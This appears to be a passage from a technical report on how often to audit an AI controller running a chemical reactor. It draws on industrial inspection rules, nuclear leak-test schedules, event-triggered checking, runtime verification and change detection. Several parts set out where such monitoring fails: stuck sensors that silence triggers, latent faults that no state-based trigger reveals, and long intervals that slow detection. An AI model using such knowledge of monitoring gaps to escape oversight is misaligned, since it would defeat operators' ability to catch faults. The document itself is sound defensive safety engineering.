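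Ageing equipment works against the effect of a clean record. Suppose that deposits in the cooling pipes add a fault rate that starts at zero and rises by 1 in 10,000 per hour for every 1,000 hours of operation. Adding this to the rate from the gamma prior gives

h(t) = 1/(100 + t) + t/10,000,000

The best interval now grows for about four months, to 1.8 hours, and then shrinks. After a year, it is 85 minutes instead of 4.2 hours, so an operator still following the original schedule would wait about three times too long between checks. The gap would keep growing until someone cleaned the pipes.

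Audits also miss faults. If each audit has a probability d of finding a fault that is present, and misses are independent, a fault stays hidden for half an interval plus one full interval for every miss, which averages

τ(2 − d) / (2d)

If each audit finds a fraction d of the faults present, the best interval is √(d/(2 − d)) times as long as with perfect audits. When d is one half, the starting interval falls from 27 to 15 minutes.

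Kaio and Osaki show that missed failures also change the shape of the schedule. With a constant failure rate, their best first interval is longer than the later ones, which are all equal, because a new system starts without a failure, whereas a system that has passed a fallible inspection may already have one. In one example with a 10% chance of a miss, the first interval is 15.1 time units and the later ones are 13.4. If inspections also raise a false alarm 10% of the time, the intervals are 20.0 and 7.7. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for inspections that both miss failures and take time, which matters for the reactor if an audit takes longer than 27 minutes.

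It is optimistic to assume that simulation audits miss faults independently, because a fault that no scenario can trigger will escape every audit. In that case, the operator would gain more by spending the same money on new scenarios than on more frequent audits.

The gamma calculation gives an hour from a year ago the same weight as an hour from yesterday. Zhang and Esposito tested how long such evidence stays useful, using 2,611 recorded job interviews conducted by an AI agent. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about the agent's reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen after an update. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes, and a reactor may be far more stable. If the reactor's operator counted only the last five weeks, or 840 hours, t would stop growing at 840 and the interval at 82 minutes, however long the controller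 ran without a fault.

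## How inspection rules in industry lengthen and shorten intervals

Factories and power stations have inspected less often after good results since at least 1943, when Harold Dodge published a plan for production lines. Most of their rules are simpler than the reactor's audit schedule. A typical rule specifies how many tests must pass, how much the interval may then lengthen and what happens after a failure, so an inspector can follow it without choosing a prior.

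### Dodge's plan for production lines

*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes Dodge's procedure. The inspector checks every unit until i units in a row have no defect, and then checks only a fraction f of later units. As soon as the inspector finds a defect, they go back to checking every unit until another i in a row have no defect.

Suppose that i is 50 and f is one in ten. If every unit has the same chance p of being defective, regardless of the others, the long-run share of units that the inspector checks is

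f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ]

The table shows the result if the factory replaces every defective unit the inspector finds.

| Defect rate on the line | Share of units inspected | Defect rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.84% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.44% |

Inspection increases as production gets worse, so in the long run no more than about 2.2% of the units customers receive are defective, however bad the line is. Most of this protection comes from the quick return to full inspection. Fifty good units alone are weak evidence, since by the rule of three they exclude only defect rates above about 6%.

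The 2.2% limit holds only if the defect rate is constant. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits defects without this assumption, but the limit is higher. In the worst case, the line makes only good units during full inspection and only defective ones during sampling. On average, nine defective units then get through before the inspector picks one, and 50 good units follow. Nine of every 60 units, or 15%, therefore reach customers defective.

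A factory line is unlikely to behave this way, but a learned controller could come closer if it passed frequent checks all winter and the operator switched to sampling just as the cooling water warmed up.

Dodge's plan accepts that some defects get through, so the reactor's operator could consider it for audits but not for guard checks.

### Switching rules for batches

Many buyers receive goods in batches, or lots, and test a sample from each. Under ISO 2859-1 (ISO, 1999), they can switch between normal, tightened and reduced inspection. They tighten inspection or stop relying on samples if quality deteriorates, and may reduce inspection to save money if quality is good.

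The standard lets the responsible authority decide whether to reduce inspection, so a good record doesn't entitle a supplier to fewer inspections. The authority has no such discretion over the protection against worsening quality. The rules also require a series of lots long enough for switching to take effect. The standard covers data and records as well as goods, so the reactor's operator could treat each week of logged control decisions as a lot.

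### Proof tests of safety systems

The reactor's temperature switch does nothing until the reactor overheats, so it could be broken for months without anyone noticing. A proof test deliberately triggers the safety system. For example, technicians could heat the sensor to 108 °C and confirm that the emergency cooling starts.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that only a proof test would reveal, and τ the time between tests. As in the cost model for audits, a failure stays hidden for τ/2 on average. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the system does not work when the plant needs it, is roughly

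PFD ≈ λτ / 2

The approximation works when λτ is small and technicians find and repair every failure at each test. If the switch develops one hidden failure in 500 years and technicians test it annually, the PFD is 1 in 1,000, the figure used to set the reactor's audit schedule. Testing every two years would save money on proof tests but double the PFD. An unnoticed controller fault would then cost €2,000 an hour instead of €1,000, and the best starting interval between audits would fall from 27 minutes to 19, so the operator would need to run more simulations.

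Engineers often set a target PFD and choose the longest interval that meets it:

τ = 2 × PFD / λ

If the estimated failure rate falls to a quarter of its previous value, the interval set by a fixed target quadruples. The audit interval in the cost model only doubles, because that model also accounts for the low cost of an audit. An operator who switches from the cost model to a fixed target can therefore justify much longer intervals with the same record.

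SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, publishes guidance on using data from working plants to adjust test intervals. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, cover performance targets and how to report and classify failures. At the time, plants' failure data varied in quality, and the industry had no consistent procedure for adjusting test intervals. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) updates that work and presents methods for revising failure rates and optimising test intervals.

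One switch fails too rarely to provide much data. *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals*, also from SINTEF, therefore groups comparable components, such as shutdown valves. The benefit is easy to calculate for a company with 60 reactors. Suppose that its engineers start with a gamma prior equivalent to one hidden failure in 500 switch-years and update it after ten years:

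| Switches in the group | Hidden failures found | Expected failure rate | Interval for a PFD of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 510 years | 12 months |
| 60 | 0 | 1 in 1,100 years | 26 months |
| 60 | 1 | 1 in 550 years | 13 months |
| 60 | 4 | 1 in 220 years | 5 months |

A ten-year record with no failures more than doubles the interval if it covers 60 switches, but barely changes it if it covers only one. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 would use a more cautious estimate of the failure rate, which the true rate has only a 30% chance of exceeding. This shortens the interval from 26 months to 22.

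A procedure from the US Federal Railroad Administration recalculates the inspection interval from the number of failed units inspectors find. It divides a large population of units into equal groups, which inspectors check one after another over the whole interval. The new interval should keep the share of failed units in service below a limit with a stated confidence. Because failures build up between inspections, the average share in service is about half the share inspectors find. If they find that 4% have failed, the average share in service is about 2%, so to meet a 1% limit they must at least halve the interval. The procedure assumes that units fail at random and at a uniform rate.

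### Leak tests of nuclear containments

US rules for nuclear power stations contain the most detailed published numbers. A containment is the structure around a reactor that should keep radioactive material inside after an accident. Operators test it in three ways. Type A tests pressurise the whole structure and measure its overall leak rate. Type B tests cover seals and other fittings where pipes and cables pass through the wall, and Type C tests cover the valves that close those pipes.

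The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011) offers two options. Option A fixes the schedule at three Type A tests every ten years and Type B and C tests at most two years apart, with separate rules for air locks. Option B, which the commission added in 1995, bases the intervals on past results but doesn't specify their lengths.

The numbers come from a guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, which Butler (2007) sent to the commission. Under Option B, a plant starts with a Type A test at least every 48 months. After two consecutive passes at least 24 months apart, it may extend the interval to 15 years in a single step. If a test fails, engineers must find and correct the cause, and the containment must pass another test before the reactor restarts. The plant can return to the 15-year interval only after the containment passes again within 48 months.

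Type B and C tests start at 30-month intervals. Two consecutive passes allow up to 120 months for Type B and 60 for Type C. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guide* (2023) endorses a later revision that raises the Type C limit to 75 months. A component that fails a test returns to 30 months until engineers have dealt with the cause and the component has again met the conditions for a longer interval.

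Several details in the guideline prevent a good record from being misleading. Only "as-found" Type B and C tests, which technicians perform before they repair or adjust a valve, count towards an extension. A component also fails if its leakage exceeds an administrative limit, which engineers set low enough to catch deterioration early. If technicians replace a valve, or modify it so much that its old results no longer apply, its test interval returns to 30 months.

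Other safeguards stay in place however good the record is. Air locks must be tested at least every 30 months. A plant that extends its Type A interval to 15 years must inspect the containment's accessible surfaces before each test and during at least three shutdowns between tests. The plant also needs its own risk assessment.

### How well the longer leak-test intervals worked

Two passed tests are very weak evidence, because a containment with a 78% chance of failing each test would still pass two in a row 5% of the time. The case for a 15-year interval therefore has to rest mostly on other evidence.

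*Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Option B of Appendix J* (Kauffman, 2002) reviews the earlier studies behind Option B. One found that local tests (Types B and C) detected 99% of leakage events. Others found that most of the risk to the public came from accidents that break or bypass the containment, so a small existing leak added little. A study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that reducing Type A tests from three every ten years to one would cause an "imperceptible" increase in risk.

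Kauffman puts the cost of a Type A test at about $1.89 million, including replacement electricity, because the work usually keeps the reactor shut down for three to five days. Skipping an audit that costs €1 saves far less, so there is much less reason to accept any extra risk.

By 2002, every operating US plant had adopted at least part of Option B, and the trend in valve failures had not changed significantly. Kauffman concludes that the change maintained safety, but cautions that this conclusion rests on risk calculations and "very limited failure data". Most plants had switched only five or six years earlier, so there had been little time to observe a ten-year interval. In 2012, an advisory subcommittee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still asking for test data from the extended intervals.

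The 2007 guideline drew on later industry surveys, which found no leaks large enough to cause a major early release of radioactive material. It estimated that extending the interval to 15 years would add less than one such release per million reactor-years. Plants had found a few cases of deterioration through visual examinations and other inspections, not through Type A tests. This is good evidence for keeping the other inspections, but weaker evidence about how long the Type A interval can safely be.

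Kauffman also expects a degraded containment to go unnoticed for longer. If only a Type A test can reveal a leak, the average time to find it rises from 20 months with three tests in ten years to 7.5 years with one test in 15 years. Plants accepted that delay because such leaks are rare and seldom serious. A hidden fault in the reactor's controller could be much more dangerous, so the operator can't cite the nuclear industry's experience to justify a similar extension.

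### The rules compared

| Rule | Evidence required | Largest permitted step | Longest interval | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge's plan | i good units in a row | From every unit to a fraction f | 1/f units on average | Inspect every unit until i in a row are good |
| ISO 2859-1 | Good quality over a continuing series of lots | From normal to reduced inspection | No time interval | Tighten inspection or stop relying on samples |
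| Proof tests with a fixed PFD target | An estimated failure rate, often from pooled data | No limit in the formula | No limit in the formula | Recalculate with a higher failure rate |
| Type A leak test | Two passes at least 24 months apart | 48 months to 15 years | 15 years | Correct the cause, pass before restart and again within 48 months |
| Type B leak test | Two as-found passes within the administrative limit | 30 to 120 months | 120 months | Return to 30 months and correct the cause |
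| Type C leak test | Two as-found passes within the administrative limit | 30 to 75 months | 75 months | Return to 30 months and correct the cause |

A rule for lengthening the interval between audits needs a minimum operating time as well as a number of passes. Two passed Type A tests allow an interval 3.75 times as long, but they take at least two years to collect. The reactor's operator could collect two passed audits in less than an hour at the starting interval. Extending the interval by the same factor would then bring it to 101 minutes, which the cost model with the example prior allows only after about 1,300 clean hours.

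The PFD formula needs an upper limit on the test interval, because a long clean record can push the estimated failure rate towards zero. The leak-test rules set fixed maximum intervals that good performance cannot extend.

Under all of these rules, uneventful operation alone does not justify a longer interval. Dodge's inspector counts units that passed inspection, and a valve's interval gets longer only after it passes leak tests. A Type A test even reproduces the peak pressure of a design-basis accident, a severe accident that the plant must be able to withstand. The closest equivalent for the learned controller would be an audit that starts at 105 °C with weak cooling, and an uneventful month at 95 °C would not count as a pass.

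### What carries over to a learned controller

Engineers can apply much of the leak-test procedure to audits. They can test the controller before retraining or adjusting it, and count the result even if they then fix the problem. They can also treat a simulated peak above 110 °C as a failed audit, although the reactor's actual limit is 120 °C. As with a replaced valve, the old controller's record should not automatically count for the retrained one.

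Pooling data is harder to justify for copies of a trained controller. Sixty valves of the same type wear separately, so they usually fail one at a time, and engineers can learn from the first failure before the others follow. Copies of a controller share every fault in their training. If a supplier changes the feedstock at 60 reactors run by these copies, every copy could choose the same wrong valve setting on the same day. If that happened, and each reactor's temperature switch independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one accident would be about 6%.

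Data from all 60 reactors can still help if the reactors operate under different conditions. But if they all use the same feedstock at the same temperature, 60 years of combined operation may reveal little more about the controller than one year at a single reactor.

Reliability engineers already have a way to account for shared failures. Suppose that two components protect a plant and either is enough. If β is the share of failures that affect both, the pair's PFD is roughly

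[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

For two temperature switches tested annually, the failure rate times the test interval (λτ) is 0.002. If 10% of failures are shared (β = 10%), the chance that both switches fail separately is about 1 in a million, but the chance of a shared failure is 1 in 10,000, so almost all the remaining risk comes from shared failures. Two copies of the same controller share nearly all faults in the trained policy (β is close to 1), so the second copy adds almost no protection against such faults.

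Longer intervals are also safer for valves than for a controller because valves wear gradually. In the industry's experience, the few containments that failed a Type A test leaked only slightly more than the limit. A valve often leaks slightly before it leaks badly, so an administrative limit can give years of warning. Deposits in the reactor's cooling pipes might give a similar warning by gradually raising the peak temperature in successive audits. But a learned controller can also switch from safe to dangerous actions as soon as a reading leaves the range in its training data, with no earlier decline for an audit to detect.

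The nearest nuclear work on software is also unfinished. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, approved methods exist for extending test intervals for general equipment, including analogue instruments and controls, but gaps remain in the guidance on how far digital equipment's self-diagnostics can justify longer intervals. Self-diagnostics help even less with a learned controller, because the processor, memory and sensors can all work correctly while the trained policy chooses the wrong valve setting.

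## Checking when the process state calls for it instead of by the clock

A fixed schedule runs as many checks in a quiet hour at 95 °C as in an hour at 105 °C, when the reactor has far less time to spare. An operator who doubles every interval because of a good record halves the checks in both hours. The main alternative is to time each check by the state of the process. Control engineers have studied this for over two decades, mostly to save radio messages and control updates.

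### Event-triggered and self-triggered checking

In event-triggered checking, a measured condition starts the check. A sensor takes cheap, frequent readings, a small program tests each one against the condition, and the full check runs only when a reading meets it. Tariverdi (2025), in *Physics-Based Communication Compression via Lyapunov-Weighted Event-Triggered Control*, gives the standard condition for control updates:

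‖e‖ > σ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the system's distance from its target state, ‖e‖ is how far the state has moved since the last update, and σ is a constant between 0 and 1. When the inequality holds, the controller gets a new update. This rule can keep a system stable, but it allows larger movements far from the target, where a reactor needs more care, so a safety check needs a condition based on the distance to the limit.

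Suppose the reactor's thermometer is read every minute, and a new simulation starts when the temperature is more than 2 °C above the path the last simulation predicted. In the worst case, the reactor is 3 °C above the path at the next reading, 4 °C above it when the new simulation finishes and 14 °C above it when emergency cooling stops the rise. The trigger is therefore safe if the predicted path stays at or below 106 °C. Each simulation covers the next 30 minutes, so as long as the reactor follows the path, the next one can start after 29 minutes. Without the readings between simulations, the limit at 95 °C was 14 minutes.

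In self-triggered checking, each check sets the time of the next by calculating from the current state how long the process will certainly remain recoverable. The reactor's ceiling formula already works this way, since it gives a shorter interval after a hotter reading. Shangguan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism*, set the interval with two rules. One applies far from the safety limit and only has to keep the system stable, while the other applies near the limit and is meant to keep the system from crossing it. They tested the design in numerical simulations.

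A timer has to allow for the worst that could happen before it runs out, so it usually starts more checks than a sensor would, as in Malik's car simulation. *Exploiting isochrony in self-triggered control* (2010) recommends self-triggering where event-triggering is not practical, and notes that engineers may prefer event-triggering for its robustness. An event trigger can respond to an unexpected disturbance at once, but a dead sensor can stop it from firing. A timer would still run out in that case, so an operator can use both and run a check when either one goes off.

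The direction of a movement matters too. A reactor 2 °C cooler than predicted is in no danger of overheating, so a trigger can ignore the difference. Tariverdi's own condition counts a movement only to the extent that it pushes the system towards instability. In 100 simulated runs of a small unstable system, this condition required 82 updates on average, compared with 145 for the standard condition, and control was slightly better. The proof covers only linear systems, and it is not yet known how well the method works with long network delays.

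A trigger is worthwhile only if the measurement uses far fewer resources than the action it starts. Tariverdi estimates that a radio message uses 500 times as much energy as a local calculation, and considers the method most effective when the ratio is at least 100. The reactor's ratio is well above 100, because a full check takes 1,200 core-seconds and comparing two temperatures takes almost no computation.

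Few designs apply triggers to the safety computation itself. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues knew of no earlier event-triggered method for reducing computation when they wrote *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025). They divide the possible states into regions according to which safety constraints restrict the controller, and within each region a formula gives the safe action closest to the proposed one. Their filter calls its slow solver only when a quick test shows that the state has left its region. The spacecraft filter by Ogri and colleagues also runs its safety computation only when triggered. A reactor simulation has no such formula, so its last result becomes less reliable as conditions change, and engineers have to choose how much change to accept before running it again.

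### A controller that learned when to act

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to choose both an action and how long to hold it, from eight possible intervals. At each update, it receives the state of the plant, the controller's recent average interval and a signal of whether a safety layer has just overridden it. The safety layer uses a simplified linear model to predict the plant's tilt at the end of the chosen interval. If the predicted tilt exceeds a threshold, the layer substitutes the action of a standard linear controller and sets the shortest interval. During training, the controller earned reward for staying near balance and for choosing long intervals, and lost reward for each override.

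Haroon and colleagues tested this on three simulated plants: a pendulum balanced upright, a cart balancing a pole, and a hovering drone that moves in a vertical plane. They compared it with a classical self-trigger, which uses a linear model to pick the longest interval over which the plant should still return towards balance fast enough. They also ran the standard linear controller at a fixed interval equal to the learned controller's average interval in one training run.

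| Plant | Average interval, classical trigger | Average interval, learned timing | Ratio | Fixed interval tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.202 s | 0.385 s | 1.91 | 0.397 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.212 s | 0.308 s | 1.45 | 0.317 s |
| Drone | 0.080 s | 0.281 s | 3.51 | 0.290 s |

The fixed-interval controller was unstable on all three plants and failed after 1.1 to 2.4 seconds on average, while the learned controller completed its 50-second runs. The same linear controller had been stable at the shortest interval.

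Two schedules with the same average rate of checks can differ greatly in safety, which is a reason not to thin checks uniformly. Suppose the reactor spends 23 hours a day at 95 °C and one hour at 105 °C. Checking every 14 minutes at 95 °C and every 4 minutes at 105 °C takes about 114 checks a day. If the same 114 checks were spread evenly, they would be almost 13 minutes apart. If the controller failed during the hour at 105 °C, the temperature could reach 129 °C before the cooling stopped the rise.

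The experiment's three failures out of three are weaker evidence for this point than they seem, because the learned controller chose different actions as well as different times. In a separate test, Haroon and colleagues fixed the interval near the learned average and trained the controller to choose only its actions. This controller did about as well as the original on the cart, with an average interval of 0.320 seconds and no overrides, and came within about 4% of it on the drone. Only the pendulum clearly needed variable timing, since the safety layer had to step in at 80.6% of updates when the interval was fixed at 0.40 seconds.

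Longer intervals also made control much rougher. A measure of the pendulum's total deviation from upright was 23 times as high as with the classical trigger, and the drone's sideways deviation was more than 16 times as high. Similar swings in a reactor's temperature would use up the margin that makes long intervals safe.

The safety layer helped make the long intervals possible. When Haroon and colleagues removed it, the average intervals fell to 0.266, 0.167 and 0.222 seconds. Replacing it with a penalty for predicted violations also shortened the intervals by 21% to 52%, and the drone's tilt exceeded the threshold in 35% of time steps.

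The study looked at the timing of control updates, not of safety simulations. A late control update is enough to make a pendulum fall over, but a skipped simulation harms the reactor only if the controller is also doing something wrong. The safety prediction was a short formula computed at every update, so the experiment doesn't show how far apart an operator can space full simulations.

### More monitoring where the estimated risk is higher

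A company that shares computers among 60 reactors has to decide which reactor to simulate next. *Adaptive Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2012) addresses a similar choice in software. Its method keeps the total computing overhead of monitoring near a target and gives a larger share to the parts of a program that seem closest to breaking a rule.

The method starts with a statistical model learned from recorded runs. When the monitor skips some events, the model estimates what probably happened in the gap. A table calculated in advance then gives the expected number of steps until a violation. Fewer steps mean higher criticality, so that part of the program receives more monitoring.

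Bartocci and colleagues tested this on a Linux file system in which a program must hold a lock before it touches certain data. They inserted a violation of this rule and monitored a random sample of function executions. In two of the three set-ups, the processor also continuously tracked one data object per program thread, chosen at random or by criticality. The table shows how often the monitor recognised the violation.

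| Share of executions monitored | No continuous tracking | Random object | Most critical object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.0% | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| 75% | 31.2% | 69.3% | 79.4% |
| 85% | 34.1% | 72.3% | 85.1% |

Most of the gain came from the extra tracking, even when the object was chosen at random. Choosing the object by criticality added 10 to 13 percentage points at the higher sampling rates but lost 7 at the lowest, probably because the risk estimate depends on monitoring and gets worse as the gaps in monitoring grow. If so, an operator who has already cut most simulations would have the least reliable information about where to run the rest, which is a reason to keep some random checks.

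More recent work tries to avoid underestimating the risk. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) use simulated runs to learn how likely a system is to move from each state to the next. Their model stores a range for each probability, and the range stays wide where data are scarce. To estimate the risk of a violation within a given number of steps, the monitor uses the values in those ranges that make the risk highest. If the data put the reactor's chance of going from "warm" to "too hot" between 10% and 30%, the monitor would normally use 30%. Scarce data therefore lead to more checks, whereas a schedule based on failure-free time can call for fewer checks even without any data from the dangerous states.

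In a simulation of two robots trying not to collide, a model that used single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while the model that used probability ranges almost always overestimated it. In a larger version of the same test, each estimate took 20 milliseconds instead of 1.8, which is still negligible compared with a one-minute simulation.

The method is weaker in the conditions where a reactor's operator would need it most. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables from the model in one test, it sometimes underestimated the risk. In the largest tests, every method's estimates were far from the correct values, possibly because violations were much rarer. Both conditions apply to a well-run reactor, since dangerous states are rare and its model will always leave out some variables.

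### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An unfamiliar state could also trigger a check. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove conditions under which a learning program can safely stop asking for help most of the time. At each step, the program receives an input and either acts alone or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the program never observes, and the product of these probabilities is the program's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The goal is for this chance to approach the mentor's own as the number of steps grows, while the share of steps on which the program asks for help falls to zero.

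The program must be able to apply an answer to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and L is a constant. In words, the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a nearby one.

That assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any program whose requests become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They divide the inputs into small sections and choose the correct action in each at random, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 requests and L = 1, the program has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action has, on average, a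 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so after about 450,000 wrong actions, the chance of having avoided a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

Requests can safely become rare if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The program must be given a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must have limited complexity, which the proof measures by VC or Littlestone dimension. With VC dimension, the inputs also must not concentrate too heavily on a few values.

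Under these conditions, the algorithm queries the mentor at random on some steps and gives more weight to the policies that match the mentor's answers. It also queries the mentor before taking an action if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. Queries of this second kind become rare because fewer and fewer inputs are unfamiliar.

The rate of random requests can fall very slowly when many quantities describe a situation. If the program plans for a million steps, the algorithm's formula sets the rate at 10% when the input is a single number and 72% when it is ten numbers. The theorem guarantees that the rate eventually approaches zero, but a reactor with ten relevant measurements might never run long enough to benefit.

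The result is still a better reason to check less than failure-free time is. A year at 95 °C with one feedstock makes those conditions familiar, but not 105 °C. An operator could log the combinations of temperature, flow and feedstock that simulations have covered, and run a new simulation whenever the reactor moves outside them. Bedei and colleagues did the reverse when they switched off their engine's checker in an unexplored region.

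The theorem compares the program with a mentor whose policy never changes, and Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe. A simulation may not meet these conditions. If its model is wrong, it would approve the same bad action every time, and an old approval may no longer hold once the cooling pipes have clogged. The program's actions in the reactor also affect what happens later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to such settings, including actions that nobody can undo. Requests for help still become rare, but the guarantee is weaker, because the program's total shortfall against the best policy may keep growing, though more slowly than the number of steps.

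### What a trigger depends on

When a trigger determines when simulations run, the plant's safety depends partly on the trigger's sensor and model. If the reactor's thermometer sticks at 95 °C, the event trigger never fires. A timer would still start a simulation, but the simulation would begin from the same false reading and pass. The operator needs a second, independent thermometer and an alarm for when the two readings diverge. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls machines, recommends monitoring how old the sensor data are, how uncertain the state estimate is, how far measurements differ from the model's predictions, and whether a proposed command is feasible.

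When Haroon and colleagues made the plants 30% lighter without updating the controllers, the classical trigger failed on the pendulum and the cart because both moved faster than its model predicted. The learned controller stayed stable, but on the cart its average interval fell by 37% and the safety layer intervened at about 14% of updates. The reactor's timer has the same weakness as the classical trigger and would run too long if a new feedstock reacted faster than engineers had assumed. Statistical drift alarms can help detect such changes.

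A trigger also has to be based on the right quantity. Suppose unreacted feed can build up while the temperature stays at 95 °C, and later react all at once. A temperature trigger would start the simulation only when the heating began, which may be too late for the cooling to control the reaction. The operator would need a trigger based on the amount of unreacted feed, which is harder to measure than temperature.

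Shared computers need spare capacity in case many reactors trigger simulations at once, just as they do when schedules reset together. If a heatwave brought all 60 reactors to 105 °C at the same time, each simulation would have to finish within 5 minutes, before its reactor passed 110 °C. One set of 20 cores can run five simulations in that time, so the company would need 12 sets, or 240 cores, most of which would be idle on a normal day.

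State-based triggers suit guard checks better than audits. A latent controller fault doesn't change the temperature until something activates it, so no threshold on the reactor's state can show that an audit is due. Unfamiliar inputs are a more useful trigger for audits, but they can't reveal a fault in a situation engineers wrongly believe they have covered, so some audits still have to run by the clock or at random. Random audits also give a less biased estimate of how often the controller goes wrong, because triggered checks mostly sample the hours when trouble is likely.

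## When to return to frequent checks

Suppose an audit finds a fault in the reactor's controller after a clean year. In the gamma calculation, one fault raises *a* from 1 to 2, which shortens the audit interval from 4.2 hours to 3.0. That is reasonable if the fault rate has stayed low and constant. But if engineers retrained the controller last week, most of the clean year's record comes from the old version, and the interval should be much shorter. The gamma calculation gives the same interval in both cases because it assumes a constant rate, so the operator needs a separate reset rule.

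### Events that make a record outdated

Like the confidence horizon, a long audit interval is justified only while the system and its use stay the same. Several events can end that:

| Event | Signal | What remains of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A new controller version in the log | As much as the operator can justify by comparing the versions |
| New equipment | The maintenance log, or a lasting change in the simulation's errors | Most of it if the new part behaves like the old one in tests, otherwise little |
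| New feedstock | Delivery papers and laboratory tests | Nothing for the new feedstock, but the old record counts again if the plant switches back |
| Sensor drift | A growing gap between two independent thermometers | Everything up to the last calibration that the sensor passed |
| Wrong process model | Simulation errors that no longer average zero | The measured temperatures, but no simulation passed since the model last matched the plant |
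| Unfamiliar states | Readings unlike those in the training data | The whole record for familiar states, and nothing for the new ones |

Operators usually know about retraining, new equipment and new feedstock in advance, so they can reset the schedule the same day. If the new feedstock reacts faster, they must also recalculate the ceiling for guard checks. The other three events can go unnoticed unless someone tests for them.

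Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, 2025) test for unfamiliar inputs in a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles. Their program measures how far the pixel values in a camera image are from those in the training images, then estimates the probability that a distance this large would arise by chance. If that probability is 1% or less in any colour channel, the vehicle treats its reading of the traffic sign as unreliable and can fall back to a simpler form of cruise control. A reactor's operator could compare recent temperatures, flows and feedstock analyses with the training data in the same way.

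### Detecting a gradual change

An audit can include one run that starts from the reactor's actual state and predicts its temperature 10 minutes later. The error is the measured temperature minus the predicted one. Suppose the errors have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C while the model fits the plant. Engineers want to know if deposits in the cooling pipes have raised the average to 0.5 °C. A single error of 0.5 °C is weak evidence of this, because about one in six errors would be at least that large even if the model still fit.

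A cumulative-sum test combines the evidence from many errors:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + eₙ − 0.25)

Here eₙ is the latest error, and 0.25 °C is half the shift the engineers want to detect. In the series below, the model stops fitting after the third check. With an alarm threshold of 2 °C, the test detects this at the ninth check, although no single error exceeds 0.9 °C.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
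|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (°C) | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Sum (°C) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.75 | 2.20 |

Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long good period can't hide a later change, whereas a clean year can in the gamma calculation.

For normally distributed errors, this rule is equivalent to adding up the logarithm of how much more likely each error is after the change than before it. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the method to the statistician E. S. Page. Later proofs showed that no test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case detection delay, if the observations are independent and engineers know the distributions before and after the change. Simulation errors only roughly meet these conditions. For example, a hot afternoon could push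 several errors in a row upwards and cause extra false alarms.

An older method, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest measurement. If it raised an alarm at any error above 1.5 °C, it would give a false alarm about every 740 checks and take 44 checks on average to detect the 0.5 °C shift. A cumulative sum with a threshold of 2.5 °C gives fewer false alarms and detects the shift in about 10 checks.

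### False alarms, delay and the check interval

The table gives approximate averages for the cumulative-sum test. The last two columns use the audit intervals at the start of the example schedule and after a clean year.

| Threshold | Checks between false alarms | Checks to detect the shift | Delay with audits every 27 minutes | Delay with audits every 4.2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 120 | 6.4 | 2.8 hours | 27 hours |
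| 2.0 °C | 340 | 8.3 | 3.7 hours | 35 hours |
| 2.5 °C | 940 | 10.3 | 4.6 hours | 44 hours |
| 3.0 °C | 2,600 | 12.3 | 5.5 hours | 52 hours |

Raising the threshold by 0.5 °C cuts false alarms by a factor of almost three and delays detection by only two checks. Lengthening the interval between checks does much more harm, because the delay grows in proportion to the interval. Reducing the frequency of checks therefore also slows the test that should trigger a return to frequent checks.

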